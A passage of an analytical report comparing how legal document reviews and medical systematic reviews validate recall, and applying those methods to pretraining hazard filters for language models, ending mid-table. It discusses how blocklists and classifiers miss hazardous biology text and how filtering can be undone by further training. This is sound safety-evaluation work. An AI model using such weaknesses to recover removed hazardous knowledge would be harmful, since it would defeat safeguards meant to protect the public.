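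People sometimes use "elusion" for a different quantity. *Results Are In*, a post on Relativity's website by Keeling, who co-wrote the study, gives an elusion rate of 3% for this review. That rate covers everything the review treated as non-responsive, including documents that people had read, so it includes the reviewers' mistakes. But 3% still sounds small for a review that missed 36% of the responsive documents.

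Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) reports that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study. They therefore had no reason to work less carefully than usual. But Cimplifi, which conducted the review, says it adds more quality control in ordinary work than it did here, so the reviewers' error rate may be higher than a client would normally get.

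### The expert's own mistakes

A blind sample still relies on one person's judgment. After coding the Redgrave sample blind, the expert reviewed again 151 documents that aiR had selected but the expert had rejected, this time with aiR's explanations and citations. The expert changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron, moved six more to "borderline".

If the ten changes were right, the sample contained at least 83 responsive documents, and the expert had missed 12% of them. The contract lawyers' recall would then be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten they had accepted. The main finding would still hold, but a difference this large could determine whether a review meets a 65% or 70% target.

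Cameron doubts that the second look was a fair test. Nobody checked whether reading aiR's reasoning might also have led the expert to reject documents the expert had accepted. No second expert judged the changes either, so the study cannot show whether aiR's reasoning had corrected the expert or merely persuaded them. A party could improve on the *Broiler Chicken* procedure by having a second lawyer code part of the sample blind, which would measure disagreement without exposing either lawyer to the software's reasoning.

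Cormack and Grossman also cite a state archivist who judged the same records twice. The two sets of decisions overlapped by 60% to 81%, depending on the category of record. If the archivist accepted the same number of records each time, a system that copied the first decisions perfectly would have scored only 75% to 89% recall when measured against the second.

This makes the order's range of 70% to 80% more demanding than it looks, because 80% may be close to the most any review could achieve when measured against an expert's blind coding. An elusion test is much easier, so a court should not treat 80% on that test as equal to 80% against blind coding.

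Cormack and Grossman add that disagreement with an expert does not make the contract lawyers' review unreasonable, because the profession widely accepts such reviews. They consider independent judgments most useful for comparing methods that do the same job. But a requesting party usually has only one review to judge, and an imperfect expert still gives that party better evidence than a formula that assumes the reviewers made no mistakes.

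### The Uber and Insulin Pricing rulings

Uber proposed to validate its TAR review in the passenger sexual assault litigation with only an elusion sample. According to ACEDS, the court rejected this in May 2024 and required samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 from the same three groups as in *Broiler Chicken*.

A New Jersey court faced a similar dispute the following year in *Insulin Pricing*. The plaintiffs and Express Scripts, one of the defendants, disagreed about five parts of the company's plan for continuous active learning. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* describes how Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh decided each one in April 2025.

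| Issue | Plaintiffs' position | Express Scripts' position | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Use all of the reviewers' relevance decisions | Keep the option of using only quality-checked decisions near the end | The company may propose this later, but must use all decisions for most of the review |
| Stopping | Pause to validate when batches are 10% responsive or less | Decide during the review | No preset stopping point |
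| Validation | Sample everything that went into TAR | Use an elusion set that leaves out quality-checked documents | Follow *Broiler Chicken* and sample everything |
| Disclosure | Hand over responsive documents from the samples and say which group each came from | Hand over the documents only | Too early to require the groups |
| Recall target | 70% to 80%, or higher | Aim for 70% or higher, with no binding target | The company's commitment is enough for now |

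The judge required Express Scripts to tell the plaintiffs before restricting the training documents and, if they object, to wait for a ruling. Grossman had given an expert opinion against picking training examples selectively once a review is under way.

Express Scripts got most of what it wanted on how to run the search, but the plaintiffs won on how to test it. Singh wrote that courts should be reluctant to impose a requesting party's measures, but that a producing party must still show that its own are reasonable. Express Scripts had planned to use the formulas from *Broiler Chicken* but leave quality-checked documents out of the sample, which Singh thought could make the recall figure "opaque and potentially unreliable". The *Broiler Chicken* formula requires all three groups of documents, so leaving one out produces a different measure.

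The decision rests on what Singh called a "limited record", so it does not require the three-group sample in every case. A company might persuade another judge to accept an elusion test if it had good evidence that its reviewers seldom reject responsive documents, but to get that evidence it would have to sample the documents they rejected.

The procedure that Singh ordered is weaker without the group labels, because the plaintiffs cannot recalculate recall themselves or tell whether the model or a reviewer missed a document. The *Broiler Chicken* table lets the requesting party do both. Singh called the request premature because the review had not started, so the plaintiffs are free to ask again.

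In 2026, in a separate case against Uber, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for a random sample of the training documents that Uber had marked non-responsive. Judge Hixson wrote that the request "has merit" (eDiscovery Today, 2026). Such a sample allows the opponent's own lawyers to check the rejected documents, whereas under *Broiler Chicken* they depend on the producing party's expert. Hixson refused the agency's other request, to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, because the production deadline was 11 days away.

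### The producing parties' objections

Producing parties have two main objections to the three-group sample, its cost and the loss of control over their own process.

A senior lawyer has to code the 3,000 documents in the sample, and senior lawyers' time is expensive. The contract lawyers in the Redgrave study worked for 1,123 hours and coded roughly 30 to 40 documents an hour. At that pace, the sample would take 75 to 100 hours. That adds 7% to 9% to the hours worked in a review as small as Redgrave's, but about 0.3% in one where people read a million documents. A review that would otherwise use an elusion sample of 2,000 documents only has to code 1,000 more.

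The objection is stronger when the case is small. It is also stronger when the test fails, because the party then has to resume its review and may have to repeat the validation. The *Broiler Chicken* order allows a party that considers the samples disproportionate to raise the matter with its opponent and then with the special master.

The aiR review, which used generative AI, took about 18 hours of lawyers' time, so reviewing a 3,000-document sample would take four to six times as long as the review itself. Companies that adopt such tools to save money are likely to press for smaller samples. But the review and sample together would still take only around a tenth of the hours that the contract lawyers worked, and the saving is only worthwhile if the review is good.

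The argument about control rests on courts' usual reluctance to allow "discovery on discovery" unless an opponent can point to a specific gap. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) finds the same reluctance in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a June 2026 decision about review by generative AI. The *Broiler Chicken* procedure, by contrast, requires the party to test its work and hand over the results even if nobody has found anything wrong. The results may include a list of its reviewers' mistakes, which an opponent can use to demand more.

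This is a good reason to let the company choose its software, training method and stopping point, as Singh did, but a weaker reason to let it choose the test, because it can then pick one that doesn't count its reviewers' errors. Express Scripts also complained that a binding recall target would apply to only one side. The *Broiler Chicken* order largely avoids that problem because its validation procedure also covers the plaintiffs' productions.

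### When the unread group is very large

The order fixes the sample of unread documents at 2,000, regardless of how many unread documents there are. This works well in Forrest's example because the samples contain plenty of responsive documents. The 95% confidence interval for recall, which combines the uncertainty in all three samples, runs only from about 35% to 40%.

The interval is much wider when responsive documents are scarce and the unread group is huge. Suppose a party has found an estimated 45,000 responsive documents and wrongly rejected 2,500, and ten million documents remain unread. Each responsive document in the sample of 2,000 then represents 5,000 unread documents.

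| Responsive documents in the unread sample | Estimated number missed in the unread group | Estimated recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 86% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 78% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 72% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 67% |

If the expert finds two responsive documents, the 95% confidence interval for the total in the unread group runs from about 1,200 to about 36,000. Recall could be anywhere from 54% to 92%, even if the other two estimates are exactly right.

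Suppose the unread group contains 10,000 responsive documents, so true recall is 78%. The sample has about a one in seven chance of containing none of them, which would put estimated recall at 95%. It has a similar chance of containing four or more, in which case the review would miss a 70% target.

The expert's mistakes also matter more here. If the expert wrongly accepts one irrelevant document in a thousand, the sample will contain about two false entries. The party would then appear to have missed 10,000 responsive documents, even if the unread group contained none.

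Estimating the number of unread responsive documents to within about a quarter would require a sample containing around 60 of them. If they make up one in a thousand documents, that means reading about 60,000 documents, or 30 times the sample in the order. At the contract lawyers' pace, this would take between 1,500 and 2,000 hours, more than the entire Redgrave review took. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but it would not correct an expert's errors in judging the documents.

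## Weighing what was missed

Recall counts every missed document equally. Missing an email in which an executive admits to price-fixing lowers recall as much as missing another copy of a price list. Both fields therefore also look at what a review missed. The *Broiler Chicken* order and the Zelis agreement make the importance of the missed documents part of the decision, and Cochrane's CESAR researchers plan to trace how each tool's errors change a review's results.

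### New and material

In litigation, a missed document counts against a review mainly if it would tell the requesting party something that matters to the case and that the production does not already show. The buyers in *Diisocyanates*, the antitrust case about foam chemicals, proposed a strict version of this test as part of a stopping rule. Review would continue until no more than 5% to 10% of the last two batches were responsive and "none of the responsive documents is novel and/or more than marginally relevant", according to eDiscovery Today's *Special Master Recommends That Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR Process* (2022). Because of the "and/or", review would continue if those batches contained a trivial document with one new detail or an important one that repeated what the buyers already had.

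Lawyers can apply the same test to a validation sample by comparing the responsive documents the review missed with those it produced. One important new document is a good reason to keep looking, even if the review has reached its recall target.

Reading the missed documents in a sample can show that a review failed to find something important, but it can't show that nothing important is left. In the earlier example of the Zelis formula, the sample contained 36 responsive documents that nobody had read, which represented about 12,000 in the collection. Even if all 36 are repetitive, by the rule of three up to 8% of the 12,000, or nearly 1,000 documents, could still contain new information.

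### The 2022 Diisocyanates decision

Francis, the special master, rejected the manufacturers' first plan partly because its recall figure ignored the documents that search terms removed. The manufacturers then agreed to validate the search terms and TAR together. They also agreed that, before ending the review, they would tell the buyers how many responsive documents the last two batches contained and what was in them. The buyers could go back to the court if they thought a manufacturer was stopping too soon.

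The manufacturers reported recall of 74% to 89%. The buyers challenged the search terms, the recall figures and the stopping points, and Francis ruled on all three in October 2022.

The special master, Francis, read samples of the documents that the manufacturers' search terms had excluded. The buyers' broader terms would have found many more responsive documents, but also large volumes of irrelevant ones. The responsive documents the manufacturers missed were "probably not of high value", and the narrower terms had captured the critical issues, so Francis recommended leaving the manufacturers' terms unchanged.

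Maura Grossman, the buyers' expert, called the recall figures "overly rosy". The manufacturers had not used a blind sample of all the groups, and Grossman said qualified reviewers disagree about how to code a document roughly 30% of the time. Francis accepted that the manufacturers' method might give higher figures than the buyers', but still found it reasonable, especially because the manufacturers' recall comfortably exceeded the lower end of the accepted 70% to 80% range.

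The buyers did better on the stopping points. Three manufacturers had stopped reviewing when 19%, 18% and 15% of the documents in their last batches were responsive. Francis recommended that they resume, and that each could presumptively stop once no more than 10% of its last two batches were responsive. Either side could try to overcome that presumption by arguing that the content of those documents justified an earlier or later stop. A modification followed two days later. The Sedona Conference cites it and describes further review for only two manufacturers, those at 19% and 15%.

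Francis wrote that the documents in those last batches were "not entirely novel" and would not have justified new search terms. But they included customers' complaints about price and supply, messages between competitors, and reports of supply disruptions. The buyers were trying to prove a conspiracy from circumstantial evidence, and the number of such messages could help them "fill in their mosaic" even if each one looked trivial.

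The difference in cost largely explains why Francis excused the search terms because the missed documents were repetitive, yet ordered more review to find other repetitive documents. The software had already ranked the documents, and at 15% to 19% responsive, a reviewer would find one responsive document in every five to seven. Francis also thought it particularly important not to stop TAR early when search terms had already excluded so much. Repetition makes a document less valuable, but it may still be worth finding if the cost is low and the amount of evidence matters.

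Francis also warned that recall alone is "of limited utility" for judging whether a party has searched reasonably for rare documents. Suppose a collection contains 50,000 responsive documents, and ten of them record an agreement to fix prices. Missing all ten lowers recall by only 0.02 percentage points. If they are among 800,000 unread documents, a random sample of 2,000 has about a 2.5% chance of containing any of them, so a reviewer would probably not detect the loss from either the recall figure or the sample.

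### Counting facts instead of documents

Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, argues that courts overestimate how much new information a further search will find. Several documents often record the same fact, so a review can miss many documents without missing many facts. If misses are random, the chance that a review with recall r misses every one of the k documents that record a fact is

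(1 − r)^k

At 80% recall, this is 20% for a fact recorded in one document, 4% for two and 0.8% for three.

Roitblat tested the idea on two collections. The first held several thousand messages about microaggressions (remarks expressing prejudice), in which software identified 100 topics. Two classifiers each found about 80% of the relevant messages, and the messages they found covered every topic. The second collection held nearly 12 million web pages in 64 categories, all treated as relevant. Roitblat shuffled the pages 2,000 times and counted how many a person would have to read to see at least one from every category. In 95% of the shuffles, 2.2 million pages were enough, which is only 18.4% recall.

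The rarest category in the second collection appeared on about one page in 714,000, or about 17 pages in all. A review with 18.4% recall would have an 82% chance of missing a fact recorded on a single page. The topics in the first collection also recurred, because the software identifies topics from words that appear together in many messages. So neither test included the kind of document that worries a requesting party most, one that records a fact found nowhere else.

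*FOMO* (2021), Roitblat's earlier paper on the subject, describes a review that found 100,000 relevant documents at 80% recall and missed 25,000. If a particular fact appears in none of the 100,000, the rule of three suggests that it occurs in fewer than three relevant documents per 100,000, so on average fewer than one of the missed documents would contain it. That is a good argument against searching further for one hypothetical fact. But a large case may depend on many facts, and if 100 of them each appear in only one document, a review with 80% recall will miss about 20.

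Roitblat says the method measures how common a fact is, not how important it is. It also excludes documents whose importance no reader recognized. In one bribery case, "chocolates" was a code word for bribes, and a lawyer who didn't know that could read an email about bribes without realizing it.

Roitblat also treats the satisfaction of the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study as a sign that low recall may be enough, but those lawyers thought they had found far more of the relevant documents than they had.

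### Stopping early in diagnostic reviews

Medical researchers can measure the effect of missed studies more directly by recalculating a review's results without them. Norman, Leeflang and colleagues (2019) did this for 48 Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests in *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*. Each meta-analysis combined the results of several studies to estimate the share of people with a disease whom the test detects and the share of people without it whom the test clears.

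The researchers replayed the screening for 400 meta-analyses, each with at least three relevant studies in PubMed, using a program that ranked the records and retrained as it went. Each time a relevant study appeared, they recalculated both figures and measured how far each was from its final value, which was based on all of those studies.

They then tried stopping early on the main meta-analysis in each review. Screening stopped when new studies changed the estimate by less than one percentage point, when the team had found 15 relevant studies, or when it had to screen 1,000 records to find another. On average, the team screened 30% of the records, found 70% of the relevant studies, and got estimates that were off by 1.3 percentage points. In earlier work, the researchers had tried to reproduce reviews' published estimates and were off by about two points on average.

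So stopping at 70% recall typically changed the result less than repeating the calculation did. However, the two errors can add up, so the new error could still do harm even though it is small. The average also hides large differences, since some estimates were off by as much as eight percentage points even with a cautious stopping rule. If a test really detects 90% of cases and a review puts the figure at 82%, a doctor would expect it to miss 18 of every 100 patients with the condition instead of 10.

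The number of studies found mattered more than the share. Norman and colleagues measured how far the last relevant study moved each estimate:

| Studies in the meta-analysis | Most that the last study moved the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 5 or more | 16 percentage points |
| 10 or more | 4 percentage points |
| 20 or more | 2 percentage points |
| 50 or more | 1 percentage point |

A review that finds 35 of 50 studies is therefore in a much better position than one that finds seven of ten, although both have 70% recall. Most of the 400 meta-analyses were small. A rule that stopped screening once recent studies moved the estimate by less than two points would have been triggered in only 91 of them, and many estimates were unreliable even with every study included.

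At 95% recall, the usual target in research on screening software, the average error was only 0.1 points. Norman and colleagues conclude that 95% is enough for an accurate main estimate but more than many reviews need. This conclusion depends on the ranking not favoring studies with particular results, as another program's might. Their ranking apparently did not, since the errors were similar when they screened the same records in random order and stopped at the same number of studies.

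The study covers only diagnostic tests, Cochrane reviews and articles in PubMed, and it measures only the combined estimates. A review may also need separate results for children or for people with early disease, and there may be few studies of either group. Norman and colleagues recommend setting a tolerance for each result in advance and screening until the review meets all of them.

### How often missed studies change the conclusion

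A recent case shows how much a few misses can matter. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, first screened 1,743 records with a fixed set of rules instead of two human screeners. A second, independent procedure gave different results for 250 records, and resolving those differences recovered three eligible studies. The review describes two of them as among its "more consequential" studies.

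Review teams also miss results in the studies they find. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* (2025) found that meta-analyses missed at least 10% of the eligible studies on average, and failed to extract 16% of the relevant results from the studies they used. If the missed studies held as many results as the others, the meta-analyses used at most about 76% of the available results, while their recall measured by studies was up to 90%.

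*Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* (Waffenschmidt, Sieben and colleagues, 2023) followed 33 single screenings for ten German assessments of medical treatments and screening programs. The screeners missed 29 relevant studies. Reference lists, trial registries and other sources would have supplied 24 of them, so the assessments would have lost five.

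To see whether those five mattered, the team recalculated the results without them. It checked whether any effect gained or lost statistical significance, and whether that would alter the overall conclusion about a treatment's benefit. No conclusion changed. The test is fairly lenient, because an effect could shrink considerably and still be significant.

The five lost studies also came from the two searches with the largest numbers of relevant studies, 34 and 20. The search on newborn screening for sickle cell anemia had only one relevant study, and a screener rejected it. Another source would have supplied the study, but otherwise the assessment would have had no evidence from that search. Waffenschmidt and colleagues add that missing studies can damage an assessment's credibility even when they don't affect its conclusion.

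Norman and colleagues summarize older research on shorter searches, which had similar results. Marshall and colleagues (2019) found that searching only PubMed changed the estimated effect by 5% or more in 19% of meta-analyses, with no consistent bias for or against treatment. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2018) found that conclusions changed in 36% of randomly chosen reviews but in only 11% of reviews with at least ten studies. The most common change was lower confidence in the result. Halladay and colleagues (2015) examined 50 meta-analyses, each with at least ten studies, and found a significant difference between studies inside and outside PubMed in one of them.

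These percentages support the finding that a missed study is most dangerous when there are few others. They are not estimates of the harm from screening software, because a study outside PubMed may differ from one that a model ranks too low.

### When one miss matters

A miss is usually harmless if many other documents contain the same information and the review missed documents roughly at random. Suppose 14 trials of a drug show an average benefit of 12 points and six trials of the same size show an average of two. The average across all 20 is nine points. A review that misses six trials at random will usually get a result close to nine. If the six it misses are instead the ones that average two points, it will get 12, even though recall is 70% in both cases.

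Legal searches can miss documents in an equally one-sided way. In Blair and Maron's case, a keyword search could find many documents about the accident and still miss those in which people who might have been to blame referred to it by euphemisms. A count of the topics found would not reveal this gap, because the accident would already be among them.

How much a missed document matters also depends on the question. An average can still be accurate with some data missing, but a lawsuit may depend on whether a company knew about a defect before a certain date. One early email can settle that, while a thousand later emails about the same defect may not. Similar questions arise in medical reviews of rare harms. If only one trial out of 20 reports a fatal reaction, leaving it out may hardly change the estimate of the drug's average benefit, but it removes the only warning of the danger.

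Someone also has to recognize that a missed document is important. The producing party knows its own files but has an interest in calling the missed documents repetitive. The requesting party knows which facts it still needs to prove, so it can better judge what is new if it can read the documents. Either party may misjudge a document early in a case, before it knows what code words mean or which meeting will matter at trial.

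## How hazard filters are checked today

Developers can check a hazard filter by running it on labeled documents and measuring its recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches. They can also train a model on the text the filter keeps and test the model on the hazardous subject. Published studies rely mainly on the second method. In none of them did people read a random sample of the text the filter kept, as an elusion test would require.

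### A blocklist and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of a filter. Researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. Their training data consisted of about 410 million web documents for pretraining and about 89 million documents, with a larger share of scientific text, for a final stage called annealing.

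The filter was meant to remove weapons-related biology knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself, as a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge. Its labels came from WMDP, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. The benchmark comes with 24,453 research papers on the biology its questions cover and 66,360 papers on general biology.

The first stage of the filter is a keyword blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers and then confirmed which terms were relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data without further review. This applied to 91.58% of the pretraining documents, or about 375 million.

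The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labeled documents. It scores the documents that the blocklist flags and removes any with a passage that scores above 0.0105. The researchers set the threshold this low because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages would have removed 2.02% of the annealing documents instead of 4.96%.

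The strong version of the filter uses only the blocklist and removes everything it flags, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak version does the same in pretraining but adds the classifier in annealing. To keep a similar amount of scientific text, the researchers replaced the documents it removed with others that the blocklist flagged but the classifier approved. A hazardous document that the classifier wrongly approved could therefore enter the training data as a replacement.

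### Where the 98% comes from

O'Brien and colleagues report that the blocklist has 98% recall. They set aside about 30,000 labeled documents for testing:

| Source of test documents | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP papers and related texts | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Rewrites of papers by a language model | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web documents labeled by a language model | 1,027 | 6,637 |

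The blocklist had 98.02% recall and 58.28% precision on the first two groups. Including the web documents raised recall to 98.21% but lowered precision to 44.02%.

The web documents could not have lowered the recall figure, because the researchers chose them from documents the blocklist had already flagged. The blocklist was therefore bound to catch all 1,027 hazardous ones. Both recall figures work out to about 194 missed documents, which is consistent with this. A hazardous web page with fewer than two blocklist terms could not be in the test. A legal review would have the same flaw if it looked for missed documents only among those the software had selected.

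The other hazardous test documents are research papers from the collection that supplied the keywords, and rewrites of those papers. The researchers kept the test papers separate from the ones they used to build the blocklist. But, as with Cochrane's trial classifier, performance on documents from one source is weak evidence about performance on documents from another. Because hazardous knowledge may also appear in lectures, news articles and exams, the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. However, for the lectures and articles, they instructed the model to keep all the technical terminology, which is what the blocklist detects. The test therefore can't measure how often the filter misses a document that describes the same thing in plainer words.

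A 95% confidence interval for the 98.02% would extend only about 0.3 percentage points either way. It would account for chance in the choice of test papers but not for the difference between those papers and the web.

O'Brien and colleagues give no recall figure for the classifier or for the two stages together. If the classifier caught 80% of the hazardous documents that reached it, the two stages together would have about 78% recall (98% × 80%).

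The precision figure doesn't carry over to the real training data either. If 44% of the pretraining documents that the blocklist removed were hazardous, at least 3.7% of the whole web collection would be hazardous, which seems far too high. The researchers looked at a few random documents that the weak filter had removed, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a canceled basketball tournament and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. They conclude that their filters probably remove a lot of harmless text. They did not measure precision or recall on the actual training data because labeling so much text would be difficult.

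### What the trained models know

O'Brien and colleagues instead treat the filtered models' low test scores as evidence that recall was high enough. The test used WMDP's biology questions, except for 405 that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the researchers did not show the model the options together, and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

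| Filter | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Options hidden (1,076 questions) | General knowledge tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) from the hazardous papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards, which suggests that the knowledge was absent and not just suppressed. But the filtered models could use an answer when the prompt included a passage containing it.

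This is strong evidence that filtering reduced the models' knowledge of these subjects. Test scores may also be closer than recall to what developers care about, much as recalculating a medical review without certain studies shows whether missing them matters. But test scores are a poor measure of recall. The strong filter removed almost twice as many annealing documents as the weak one, yet the model trained with it did slightly worse on one version of the test and slightly better on the other. With 868 questions, chance alone can move a score by about three points.

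The researchers also built the blocklist from the same literature as the WMDP questions, since their collection of hazardous papers includes ones used to write them. If that literature leaves out a dangerous subject, the filter may miss it and the questions won't reveal the gap. The models were fairly weak, because the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one could answer half of WMDP's biology questions. A more capable model might learn more from the hazardous text the filter missed.

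Filtering results from one kind of model may not apply to others. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the effects of filtering could be reversed with relatively few resources in models trained on protein sequences.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested filters for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They had no labeled documents, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model produced harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version of it trained to be helpful without refusing produced harmful ones by answering WMDP questions.

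They tried six classification methods and compared most of them by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of forbidden content, had an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labeled examples scored 0.94. An F1 of 0.94 could mean perfect precision with 89% recall, or perfect recall with 89% precision. The difference matters for a hazard filter, because at 89% recall it leaves about one in nine hazardous documents in the training data.

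Running Sonnet on the entire training set would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small model and also tried adding Sonnet as a second step. Models trained on the output of this two-step filter scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real training documents differ from the synthetic ones. The classifier that did best on labeled documents made the filter worse in practice, which is a good reason to distrust any recall figure that comes only from synthetic text.

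Anthropic also used the results of trained models to choose the threshold. It trained a model on data filtered at each of several thresholds and compared the loss of weapons knowledge with the loss of useful knowledge. At the threshold it selected, 0.939, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, which is the 33% relative drop Anthropic reports.

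This drop doesn't show what share of the harmful text the filter caught. The filter may have caught much more than a third, because a model can answer some of the questions from ordinary chemistry and biology, which the researchers wanted to keep. The drop may also be slightly larger than it would be in a new test, because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the scores. Cochrane's developers avoided this problem by testing their threshold on separate records.

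Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of ±0.4 points for the model's test scores, but not for the filter's recall. They also read samples of the text that the classifier had flagged and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. This checked precision, not recall, because reading flagged text cannot show what the classifier missed.

### How much missed text matters

Two other studies tested what happens when a filter's labels are wrong. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. To create the labels, software identified medical tokens from another language model's internal activity. Their best classifier had an F1 of 0.894, but this measures agreement with those labels, which they describe as noisy.

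Rathi and Radford then changed some of the classifier's decisions at random. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, while further errors had less effect. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removed more text. The lower threshold also removed more harmless text, so it worked well only when the model was large enough to learn the other subjects from what was left.

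Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, ran an experiment in which they knew the filter's exact recall. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and deliberately left some Spanish stories in. With ordinary filtering, the models' Spanish improved quickly even when only a few Spanish stories were left in.

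Selective gradient masking, an alternative tested in the same study, reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject, confines what the model learns from labeled documents to that part, and deletes the part after training. Unlabeled Spanish stories also mostly changed the reserved part. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabeled, the finished model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. If this also works in large models, developers could tolerate lower recall. But the largest model in the study had 254 million parameters, and hazardous biology is much harder to separate from ordinary biology than Spanish is from English.

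The errors in both of these tests were random, but a real filter is more likely to miss documents that have something in common. For example, O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text, so it could miss most of the hazardous documents in another language.

The studies also leave open whether larger models need better filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of deliberately corrupted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous text, the number of missed documents matters more than the percentage missed. A filter with 98% recall misses 2,000 hazardous documents out of 100,000, but 200,000 out of ten million.

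Shilov and colleagues also cite the blocklist's scores, 98% recall and 44% precision, as those of O'Brien's classifier. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish any scores for the classifier.

### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they evaluated the result.

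Reflection's more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its passage on filtering covers sexual content and personal data, leaves filters for specific harms to future work and gives no recall figure. The report gives much more detail on the finished model, which refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. Outside companies also tested the model, including its resistance to attacks.

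The table shows which of the checks used in law and medicine each source reports for its filter. The entries for Reflection refer to its passage on filtering.

| Source | Recall target set in advance | Random sample of retained text | Blind expert coding | Interval for recall | Outside review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Peer review of the study |
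| Chen and colleagues | No | No | No | No | None reported |
| Rathi and Radford | No | No, but a test on machine-labeled web text | No | No | None reported |
| Shilov and colleagues | No | No, but exact recall known for Spanish | No | No | None reported |
| Reflection | No | No | No | No | Of the model only |

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) published their study, with the same figures for the blocklist, at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. Their filtering code and the web collection they used are public, so an outsider could rerun the filter and sample what it keeps, which is impossible when a developer keeps its training data private. Some data is also kept private for safety reasons. The researchers who studied protein models withheld both the filtered data and the data they had removed, because releasing them could help someone undo the filtering.

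## What hazard filtering could borrow

A developer could test a hazard filter much as lawyers test a document review. Experts would read random samples of the text the filter removed and the text it kept, and the developer would estimate recall from their findings. Most of the legal and medical methods would need little change, but the recall targets are harder to transfer because a filter's mistakes can hurt people who had no say in setting the target. Where the comparison below goes beyond a named source, it is an argument by analogy from law and medicine.

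### A target with a consequence

A developer can set its recall target before the test, as Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to do. It would need to name the collection the target covers and define hazardous text precisely enough that two experts working separately would mostly agree on what counts.

Missing the target also needs to have a consequence. Under the Zelis agreement, a party that falls short of 70% recall has to review more documents. For a developer, the natural rule is that training doesn't start until the filter meets its target. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that developers may not discover that their filtering failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Testing the filter before training would catch the failure sooner.

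Failing the test would also cost a developer less than it costs a litigant, who has to pay people to resume reading. The most demanding filter O'Brien and colleagues tried used 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. A developer that failed could lower the classifier's threshold and run the filter again, using a similar amount of computing power. Most of the extra expense would be experts' time, because each attempt needs a fresh sample and, as with repeated stopping tests, has to meet a stricter standard of proof.

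If the filter fails after the developer has trained the model, the developer could plan its other safeguards as if there were no filter.

### Testing on real documents

Cochrane's developers trained their classifier on one collection, set its threshold on another and tested it on a third. O'Brien and colleagues also divided their labeled documents into training, validation and test sets, and used the validation set to tune the blocklist. They kept every rewrite of a paper in the same set as the original, so no test document was a paraphrase of a training document. But their three sets all came from the same sources, unlike Cochrane's.

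Grossman and Cormack distinguish between vetting a tool by measuring it on past collections and validating a particular review. They say neither can replace the other. The labeled biology papers are suitable for vetting. About a third of the test documents are hazardous, so a developer can compare several filters on them without labeling anything new. To validate a filter, the developer has to sample the actual training collection. Synthetic documents like those Chen and colleagues generated can't replace that sample.

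### Every route into the training data

The sample in the *Broiler Chicken* order left out documents that search terms had already removed. Grossman and Cormack later published a model protocol, adapted from that order, that includes them. It samples 400 documents that the review found, 400 that people rejected, 1,600 that TAR excluded and 1,600 that keywords excluded. An expert codes all 4,000 blind.

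Most of these groups have a counterpart in a filter that uses a blocklist and then a classifier:

| Legal review | Hazard filter |
| --- | --- |
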